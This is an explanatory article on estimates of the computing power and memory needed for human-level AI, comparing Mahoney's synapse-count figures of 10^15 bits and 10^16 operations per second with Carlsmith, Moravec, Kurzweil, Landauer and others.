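# How much computing power human-level AI needs: the estimate of 10^15 bits and 10^16 operations per second, and whether better algorithms could lower it

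## What does the estimate say, and how is it worked out?

Human-level AI is a system that can do the intellectual work people are paid for about as well as they do it. Nobody knows how much computing hardware such a system needs. One common way to estimate it is to start from the human brain, which already does this work. The method is to count the brain's parts, estimate how often they act, and convert the results into units used for computers. Matt Mahoney, a programmer who specialises in data compression, did this in an April 2008 message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence. He arrived at about 10^15 bits of memory and 10^16 operations per second.

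A bit is the smallest unit of stored information, either 0 or 1. 10^15 bits is a million billion bits, or 125 terabytes. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding two numbers, and a computer's speed is measured in operations per second (OPS). Many authors prefer FLOP/s, which counts only operations on floating-point numbers, which are stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. All of these figures are rough, and an estimate of this sort is a good one if it is correct to within a factor of ten.

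### From text compression to hardware

Mahoney came to the hardware question through his work on text prediction. In 1999 he proposed that a machine needs only to predict text to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He wrote a neural-network text compressor the following year. In 2006, according to his *The Future of AI* (2025), he set up the Large Text Compression Benchmark. It became the basis of the Hutter Prize, which pays programmers for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia into less space.

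Compression and prediction are nearly the same problem. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely strings of text and long codes to unlikely ones, and the best code for a string with probability P is about log2(1/P) bits long. Computers can easily assign the codes once they have the probabilities. The hard part is estimating the probabilities, such as how much likelier "roses are red" is than "roses are rod". In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009, Mahoney applied this to the Turing test. Suppose a program could work out the probability of any string as people implicitly do. Given a question q, it could compute the probability of each possible answer a as P(qa)/P(q), the probability of question and answer together divided by that of the question alone. If it chose answers with those probabilities, the judge could not tell them from a person's.

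Mahoney described a three-way trade-off between speed, memory and compression, with the best programs limited by the hardware they ran on. In theory, a program's model of the text needs no more memory than the compressed file takes up. Real programs often used 10 to 50 times as much, because a more compact model would have made them too slow. How well a machine can predict text therefore depends partly on its memory and speed, and Mahoney wanted to know how much of each would be enough.

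The benchmark's test file is a gigabyte, roughly the amount of language a person takes in and produces over a lifetime. At about one bit per character, it should compress to around 10^9 bits, which matches the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of what a person remembers. He was puzzled that counting the brain's connections gives a number a million times larger.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

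The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, takes this count from Azevedo and colleagues. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon to the places where it meets other cells.

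Those meeting places are called synapses. When a spike arrives at a typical synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and changes the voltage in the receiving cell. The size of the effect varies between synapses, and some make the receiving cell more likely to fire while others make it less likely. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse.

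Artificial neural networks are modeled on this outline. Each connection between two units has an adjustable number, called a parameter or weight. The computer multiplies the incoming signal by the weight and adds the result to the receiving unit's other inputs. Based on this parallel, the estimate counts each synapse as one stored number and each use of a synapse as about one operation.

The parallel is loose, but it need not be exact. Carlsmith points out that his own figures assume only that a computer with enough floating-point operations could do the brain's tasks, not that the brain itself performs anything like those operations.

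### The arithmetic

Mahoney's April message survives in a reply from another member of the list, who quoted it passage by passage. The calculation has few steps:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons.
2. Each has somewhat under 10^4 synapses. Mahoney cited a figure of 8,000 for mouse cortex, from the Blue Brain simulation project, and had seen nothing more accurate for humans. That gives 8 × 10^14 synapses, or in round numbers 10^15.
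3. Each synapse holds one bit, so the memory is 10^15 bits.
4. The brain's response time is 100 milliseconds, a tenth of a second. If the computer has to go through every synapse once in that time, it needs 10^15 ÷ 0.1 s = 10^16 operations per second.

Two of the inputs are conventions more than measurements. Nobody had shown that a synapse stores exactly one bit, and step 4 charges a single operation for each visit to a synapse. Written out in general form, with those assumptions visible, the estimate is:

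**memory = synapses × bits per synapse**

**speed = synapses × updates per second × operations per update**

Everything is a product, so an error in any input passes straight through to the result.

| Inputs | Memory (bits) | Speed (OPS) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008: 10^15 synapses, 1 bit each, 10 updates per second, 1 operation per update | 10^15 | 10^16 |
| Ten times as many synapses | 10^16 | 10^17 |
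| Ten bits per synapse | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| 100 updates per second | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Ten operations per update | 10^15 | 10^17 |

Errors in the three inputs to the speed formula also multiply. If each input were ten times too low, the true figure would be 10^19 operations per second, and if each were ten times too high, it would be 10^13.

People on the mailing list disagreed about the inputs by this much. In June 2008 Mahoney again gave the brain 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, but now allowed a cycle of 20 to 100 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds the speed rises to 5 × 10^16 operations per second. Porter (2008), in *IBM, Los Alamos scientists claim fastest computer*, a reply that quotes Mahoney, objected to counting only one bit per synapse. Ed Porter argued that a synapse has short-term and long-term weights and that its effect can be positive or negative, so two bytes (16 bits)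 would be more accurate. For 10^15 synapses, that makes 1.6 × 10^16 bits. In an earlier message the same day, Porter had put the number of synapses between 10^12 and 10^15. The low end relied on a claim that only one synapse in a hundred is really effective. With 10^12 synapses, both of Mahoney's results would be a thousand times smaller.

The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, published a similar estimate, which assumes up to 10^11 neurons with up to 10^4 connections each, firing up to 100 times per second. Multiplying these gives 10^17 operations per second. The author then divided by ten, because all the inputs were maximums and the brain does not run at full capacity, and so also arrived at 10^16. This only weakly supports Mahoney's figure, because the two calculations use the same neuron and synapse counts and agree on speed only after the author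 rounded by intuition.

By 2023, Mahoney estimated that a brain-sized network would have 6 × 10^14 parameters. With one bit and ten updates per second for each parameter, the network would need 6 × 10^14 bits and 6 × 10^15 operations per second. These figures are somewhat lower than 10^15 bits and 10^16 operations per second, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

### What a machine needs besides the weights

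The formulas leave out which two neurons each weight connects. A computer must store this information to use the weight, whereas in the brain the synapse's physical position determines it. *The Jaguar Supercomputer* (Mahoney, 2009), a message about what was then one of the world's fastest machines, calculates how much memory this takes. It treats the brain as a table with 10^11 rows and 10^11 columns, one for each neuron, and an entry wherever two neurons connect. Only 10^15 of the 10^22 cells are filled. Storing the whole table would take 10^10 terabytes. Storing a list of the filled cells, with a four-byte pointer for each, takes 4,000 terabytes, 32 times the original 10^15 bits.

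Mahoney got around this by using the fact that nearby neurons are more likely to connect. He divided the brain into a million cubes of one cubic millimetre, each with 10^5 neurons and 10^9 synapses, and gave each cube its own processor. The table for each cube is small enough (10^10 cells) to store in full, and a cell's position identifies the neurons it joins, so no pointers are needed. At one bit per cell, which he had estimated in June 2008, each cube takes 1.25 gigabytes, and a million cubes take 10^16 bits.

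The drawback is that the processor now works through the empty cells too. Mahoney assumed an update every few tens of milliseconds and put the load at 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second for each cube. Across the million cubes that is 10^17 to 10^18, ten to a hundred times his figure of the year before. His view of the brain had barely changed between the two messages. The figure rose because he was now designing a machine, which needs operations that a count of synapses leaves out.

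Porter thought even this kind of estimate was too generous to computers, because it assumes that a processor can fetch the weights as fast as it can do arithmetic on them. Connections in the brain are irregular, so a simulation has to keep accessing scattered places in memory. Porter estimated that a processor of 2008 could read and rewrite only about 10^7 scattered locations per second. Keeping up with 10^12 to 10^15 synapses, each active about once per second, would therefore take 10^5 to 10^8 processors, however fast each one could multiply. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this problem out. He assumes that memory and communication are adequate and estimates only FLOP/s, and he warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

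Mahoney's June 2008 scheme treated each synapse as a single bit and processed 128 of them per instruction, whereas a floating-point operation multiplies or adds two multi-bit numbers, each with an exponent. So 10^16 one-bit operations per second need much less circuitry than 10^16 FLOP/s, though writers often compare the two.

### Copying the brain, or doing its work

People use numbers like these to answer three different questions, and much of the argument about the numbers comes from confusing these questions.

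Copying the brain's processing could well take more than 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith lists several kinds of signalling that are left out of a count of ordinary synapses: chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of neurons, junctions that pass electrical signals directly between cells, and possible contributions from glia, the non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought only played a supporting role. A faithful copy would have to include any of these that matter much to thinking.

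Another question is how much computing would be enough for human-level AI. Mahoney was trying to answer this one. In April 2008 he reminded the list that the aim was to do the work people are paid for, not to duplicate a brain. A working copy of a brain would be enough, since it could do whatever the original does, but a system could also leave out much of the biology and still do the work. A sufficient budget is an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not sufficient, though he means enough for the full range of the brain's cognitive tasks, which is broader than paid work.

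"Given the right software" is a demanding condition. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. By any version of the formulas, a cheap computer has more than enough capacity for 302 neurons. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Counting synapses cannot establish the minimum computing power needed, because it shows only what one working design, the brain, uses. Another design might use what this report calls an algorithmic shortcut to reach the same ability with far less memory or far fewer operations. Carlsmith says explicitly that none of his methods points directly to the minimum, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute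 requirements for AGI*, likewise treats the brain's computation as an upper bound and argues for a lower figure.

Mahoney suspected that the minimum was lower too. In the April message he guessed that modelling language alone, without sight or movement, would need at least 10^12 bits and about 10^13 OPS, a thousandth of each of his figures for the brain. In June, in the message that Porter quotes, he doubted that a machine needs 10^15 bits to hold the 10^9 bits of Landauer's estimate. The following year he distinguished between reproducing a particular person's brain and producing "a" brain good enough to pass the Turing test. To reproduce a particular person, the machine has to contain everything that sets that person's behaviour apart from everyone else's, which he put at 10^9 bits. He supposed that a machine that only has to pass the test could need less.

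None of this shows that human-level AI could run on much less computing power. One argument against it is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution would have produced a more efficient design if one were possible.

### Running a system and training it

Both of Mahoney's numbers estimate what it takes to run a system that already has its abilities. The figure of 10^16 operations per second is an estimate of run-time compute. A modern AI system gets its abilities through training, in which a computer runs the network repeatedly on examples and adjusts its parameters a little each time. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, so it can be compared with a rate of 10^16 operations per second only if we also know how long the machine runs.

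Training a system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which uses about 10^10 floating-point operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer that performed 10^16 of these operations per second could classify a picture in a millionth of a second but would need about 17 minutes for the training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played about five million games against itself during training.

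Training consists largely of running the system, so a network that takes more computation to run generally takes more to train. But a laboratory could own a machine fast enough to run a human-level system and still be unable to afford the computation needed to train one. Mahoney ended his 2009 calculation with a similar reservation, noting that having the hardware "is a different problem than writing the software or obtaining appropriate training data".

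## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

The brain does not carry out operations the way a computer does, so nobody can count them directly. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, but an engineer can work out how many bricks would do the same job. Researchers have tried to do this for the brain in four ways. They add up the computation needed to model its cells, scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, or compare how quickly brains and computers move information. The estimates run from about 10^12 to more than 10^20 operations per second. Mahoney's 10^16 is near the middle of that range, but this is only modest support for it, because the methods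 measure different things and some of them share inputs.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, left synapses out of his speed calculation altogether. He started from the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robot-vision programs do a similar job. His calculation has four steps:

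1. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the retina to the rest of the brain. Each one signals differences in brightness, across space or over time, in one patch of the image. In effect, the retina checks a million places for an edge or a movement.
2. It does this for about ten images per second, which makes 10^7 detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program takes about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^7 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
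4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Scaling up gives 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec wrote this as 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. It is a hundredth of Mahoney's figure.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons. This allows a million instructions per second for each group, and the program can use any method that gives the right output. His edge detector already works this way. The 10^9 instructions per second for the retina come to only ten for each of its roughly 100 million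 neurons, far too few to imitate the cells one by one.

Moravec also looked for support in chess. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match the chess processing of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, a third would have sounded plausible too, so the chess comparison adds little support.

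The retina calculation has two weak points. The more obvious one is step 1, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists have also found it anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapting to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps between points.

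Two newer models of the retina would need 10,000 to 100,000 times the computing power given in step 3. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer neural network to predict when cells in a salamander's retina would fire in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that a version covering 2,500 cells would use about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. The figure for a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells is about 10^14 FLOP/s.

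The other weak point is the scaling in step 4. Moravec scaled by volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain simulation, objected that the retina and the brain are too different to scale by volume, and preferred to count neurons. The brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the result from 10^14 to 10^12. Counting synapses instead gives a factor of up to a million. Across this range of factors, Moravec's retina figure becomes 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural-network figures become 10^16 to 10^20.

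Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence. The amount of computation these networks need depends on choices about image size and layout that nobody has shown to be necessary. The networks also have to predict the firing of individual cells, which seems to take more computation than useful vision does. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide. An efficient image classifier can sort much larger colour images into a thousand categories, ten times a second, using half as many FLOP/s.

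### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on adding up the cost of modelling the brain's cells, which is also roughly what Mahoney did. The difference is in what they count. Mahoney counted visits to synapses, whereas Carlsmith counts spikes that arrive at them:

**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second**

**10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

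Mahoney's figure falls within this range partly by luck, because his high synapse count and frequent updates offset the very small amount of computation he assumed per update.

The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten. Most estimates give 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and Mahoney's total of 10^15 is at the top of the resulting range. Synapses are hard to count because they are too small to see without an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death.

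Authors disagree more about how often neurons fire. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's shorter account of his findings, lists the rates that earlier authors assumed. Several used 10 spikes per second, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 in 1998. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second for each of 10^14 connections, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

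These rates now look too high, mainly because firing uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. Even with assumptions that tended to understate the energy each spike uses, he got only 0.94. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body does. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

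Mahoney counts ten updates per second for every synapse, whether or not a spike has arrived, so this number is not a firing rate. If the computer could skip synapses that receive no spike, 10^15 synapses at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second would take only 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, at one operation per spike, which is 10 to 100 times less than Mahoney's figure.

Other ways of organising the computation raise the estimate. Many brain simulations update every synapse, even idle ones, at fixed intervals, often once per millisecond. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even at one operation per update. Mahoney's 2009 supercomputer design also processed idle connections and fell in the same range. Carlsmith regards updating idle synapses as an engineering problem and leaves those operations out, but he admits that his estimate depends heavily on this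 choice. The choice can change the answer by more than the uncertainty about the synapse count does.

### How much work is one spike?

In the simplest model, a program only adds the synaptic weight to a running total, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations to cover what this model leaves out. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) estimated 40 operations for the way a spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least ten more for learning.

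Learning is one of the least certain parts of the calculation, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. In artificial networks, the usual method passes backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to an error, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. If the brain's learning takes a similar share, it only doubles the total. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 operations per spike for learning. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for a higher figure. He suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, which are much more numerous than synapses.

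The brain's other signals probably add less. Many are slow or infrequent. For example, a neuron may need to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical that spreads to whole groups of cells. Glia and other non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. To do most of the brain's computing, they would have to do it with a small share of its energy. Carlsmith therefore guesses that these signals would not raise the total much, though he bases this partly on how little attention most computational neuroscientists pay to them.

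### How much work does one neuron do?

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires, which may add significantly to the computation. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron every millisecond, while an average synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The more frequent checks roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons.

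The number of operations in each check depends on the model. A unit in an artificial neural network only adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the total. Eugene Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary for matching what the brain can do, and uses it for the upper end of his range. At 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, it gives 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

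The main reason to doubt this ceiling is that these models treat the neuron as a single point. Most signals reach a neuron through its dendrites, which are branching fibres, and signals on the same branch can affect one another before they reach the cell body. One neuron might therefore compute as much as a small network. Kurzweil allowed for this in 2005 by assuming 1,000 calculations for each use of a synapse. At about 10^16 uses per second, he estimated that simulating a particular person's brain closely enough to preserve their personality would take at most 10^19 calculations per second.

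Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the grant-maker, suggested why dendrites may not add so much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one operation, and each application of a more complicated rule takes ten. A neuron without branches needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own rule. The branches take 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 operations, and combining their results takes another 20. The total is 1,120, or 11 percent more. Because a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, the number of operations can rise by at most a factor of about 11.

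This argument assumes that the program performs an operation on every input at every time step. If it only performs operations when spikes arrive, the baseline is much lower, and recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the number of operations by 100 or more. Carlsmith points this out himself, and it makes the tree argument hard to combine with his low count of spikes.

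David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) produced the best-known evidence for a much higher estimate. They took a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, fed random signals into its 1,278 synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the simulated cell would do. They needed a deep network, with seven layers of 128 channels each, to match the cell accurately at a resolution of one millisecond. That network scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

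They also found that most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse whose effect lasts longer than that of other common receptors and depends on the local voltage. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict its behaviour.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond of simulated time and the other six about 3.4 million together, or roughly 10 million in total. Each step counts as two floating-point operations, so simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 200,000 times Mahoney's figure.

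| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial network unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| The detailed simulation that this network imitates | very roughly 10^13 | very roughly 10^24 |

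The result shows that a simple sum of inputs describes this simulated cell poorly, but not that human-level AI needs 10^21 FLOP/s. The team described their network as an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might do the same job. Their network had to predict the voltage and the timing of each spike, and nobody knows whether thinking depends on either in such detail. An earlier study by Poirazi and colleagues (2003) set a looser target and needed much less computation. It found that a two-layer network could account for 94 percent of the variation in the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, while a single-layer network accounted for 82 percent.

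A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. To test whether a neuron is good at computing, Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of the grant-maker's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. If one could, the case for the higher figures would be much stronger.

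The estimates rise as a model includes more biology. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that emulating a whole brain, or simulating it by copying its workings, would take 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the chemistry of metabolism, and 10^43 for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people thought the necessary level of detail would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. But they were discussing how to copy a brain, and people who attend such a workshop aren't a representative sample of neuroscientists.

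### Starting from what AI systems can do

Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP/s.

To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess what fraction of the brain the classifier replaces and how much more computation it would need to see as well as a person. In his middle case, it replaces 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, and would need 100 times as much computation. This gives 10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^16 with the smaller fraction. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

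He calls these inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does far more than label images, and its activity changes with an animal's movements, so the question of what share of it an image classifier replaces may not have a clear answer. Still, the calculation gives some idea of what a very high estimate would imply. For this method to give a figure much above 10^17 FLOP/s, EfficientNet-B2 would have to use only about a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1 percent of the primary visual cortex, which is itself only part of the visual cortex.

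Other people have made similar estimates from other abilities. Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a program would need 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. He assumed that this task uses 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Eric Drexler (2019) used a speech-recognition system that ran on 10^9 FLOP/s and a translation system that needed 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. He assumed that these tasks use 0.1 percent and 1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^12 and 10^13. Drexler's estimates are among the lowest, but the fractions are again guesses, and neither system understood speech or text as fully as a person does.

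### Energy and communication

A computer must give off heat when it erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat for each bit, now known as the Landauer limit. (Thomas Landauer, who estimated the size of human memory, is a different person.) At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second.

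An ordinary floating-point operation erases at least as many bits as there are in its result. If eight-bit numbers are precise enough, as Carlsmith guesses, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform up to about 10^21 of these operations per second. Current designs for multiplying two numbers erase about 512 bits each time, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

These figures limit computers that work like today's. They would limit the brain only if its useful steps erased about as many bits as a floating-point operation does, and in principle a machine can compute while erasing very few. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the physicists and computer scientists he asked thought the true requirement was far lower, because brain tissue seems to use much more energy per signal than the minimum.

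Another approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017, moves about ten times as much within the chip and 300 times as much in and out of it, and it performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. If evolution and Nvidia's engineers were equally good at balancing communication against calculation, the brain's computing power would be no greater than the chip's. But the balance in computers has changed over time, and the V100 compares much less well with the brain on energy use and memory.

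AI Impacts, a research group, used the same idea and got a much higher estimate. It measured communication by how many connections in a large random network a computer can follow per second, and found that eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they could follow per second. It then counted every spike through a synapse as one connection followed, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 connections per second for the brain. Multiplying the two ranges gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This result includes Mahoney's figure but doesn't independently support it, because it starts from the same synapse counts and firing rates as the cell-by-cell method.

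### Comparing the estimates

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. On that view, 10^16 is a reasonable guess at how much is enough, and is somewhat more likely to be too high than too low. He asks readers to treat all his numbers as tentative. His training is in philosophy, he relied heavily on conversations with more than 30 experts, and he suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower figures. He also says the low and high ends of his main range are neither principled nor fully independent of each other.

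On balance, he finds the reasons for going below 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than the reasons for going above it, and Byrnes also argues for a lower figure. Counting parts can give too high a number. For example, the V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of 10^14 FLOP/s.

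Counting synapses could likewise overestimate the computation needed. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) reported that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of several thousand neurons. If so, many neurons are doing the same job, perhaps because each one is unreliable, and a program could, as Moravec assumed, imitate the group without imitating each neuron. But nobody has built a working model of the brain at any level of detail, so a count of synapses could also leave out something that matters.

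In the table below, estimates based on copying the brain's biological detail are mostly higher than those based on matching what a part of the brain achieves.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 10^12 to 10^13 | Speech-recognition and translation systems, scaled up by a guessed share of the brain |
| Moravec | 10^14 | Efficient programs that match the output of groups of neurons, scaled up from the retina by volume |
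| Christiano | 10^14 or less | Computing power of a chip that moves information at least as fast as the brain |
| Kurzweil, sound location | 10^14 | A program that locates sounds, scaled up by a guessed share of the brain |
| Carlsmith, cell by cell | 10^13 to 10^17 | Spikes arriving at synapses, plus the cost of working out when neurons fire |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | An image classifier, scaled up by guessed factors |
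| Mahoney | 10^16 | One simple operation on every synapse, ten times per second |
| Kurzweil, synapse count | 2 × 10^16 | 200 calculations per second for each of 10^14 connections |
| AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Spikes through synapses, converted at the ratio found in supercomputers |
| Retina networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | Predicting the firing of retinal cells, scaled up to the brain |
| Kurzweil, upper bound | 10^19 | Simulating a particular person's brain, including work done in the dendrites |
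| Beniaguev's network | 2 × 10^21 | Predicting every neuron's voltage and spikes to the millisecond |
| Landauer limit | 7 × 10^21 | Bits that 20 watts can erase at body temperature |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^43 | Emulating a brain, from groups of neurons down to single molecules |

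## How much memory does the brain use?

Estimates of the brain's memory range from about 10^15 bits, based on counting synapses, to about 10^9 bits, a million times less, based on testing what people can recall. Mahoney used both figures in November 2009, when he told a mailing list how much data it would take to copy one person's brain. Two days later, he admitted that he could not fully explain the difference.

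The two figures imply very different hardware requirements. A memory of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. Storing 10^15 bits would fill the memory of about 5,000 high-end gaming graphics cards.

### What people can recall

The lower figure comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line running from the past to the future. Landauer measured people's memory the way engineers measure a line's capacity, by comparing what goes in with what comes out.

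Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took a test, often true/false or multiple choice so that even a vague memory would help. In many cases a second group took the test without studying the material, which showed how many answers people could get right by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

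The mathematician Warren Smith (2006) goes through one of these calculations in *Information content of human intelligence and life*. People guessed words missing from a passage. Those who had never seen the passage got 48 percent right, and those who had read it in full got 63 percent. Landauer counted the improvement as log2(63/48), or about 0.4 bits per word, which is 1.2 bits per second at the speed people read. The rate was 2.3 bits per second for pictures, and also between one and three for the other materials.

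*Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* describes a different model that Landauer used for pictures. The model assumes that the brain gives each picture a random code, and that people make mistakes when two pictures happen to get the same code. Longer codes are less likely to match, so the error rate shows how long the codes must be. Brady and colleagues applied this model to adults who were right 93 percent of the time when picking out the picture they had seen, and got 13.8 bits per picture. A code of that length is enough to tell about 14,000 pictures apart, but it does not describe what any of them looks like. Landauer's bits measure how well people can tell what they have seen from what they haven't, which may take much less information than the brain keeps.

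Gaining two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years adds up to between 2 and 3 × 10^9 bits. Landauer also estimated that people lose about a billionth of what they know every second, which brings the total down to roughly 10^9. At those rates, a person's memory would level off at 2 × 10^9 bits however long they lived. According to Smith, Landauer was uncomfortable with how crude his estimate of forgetting was.

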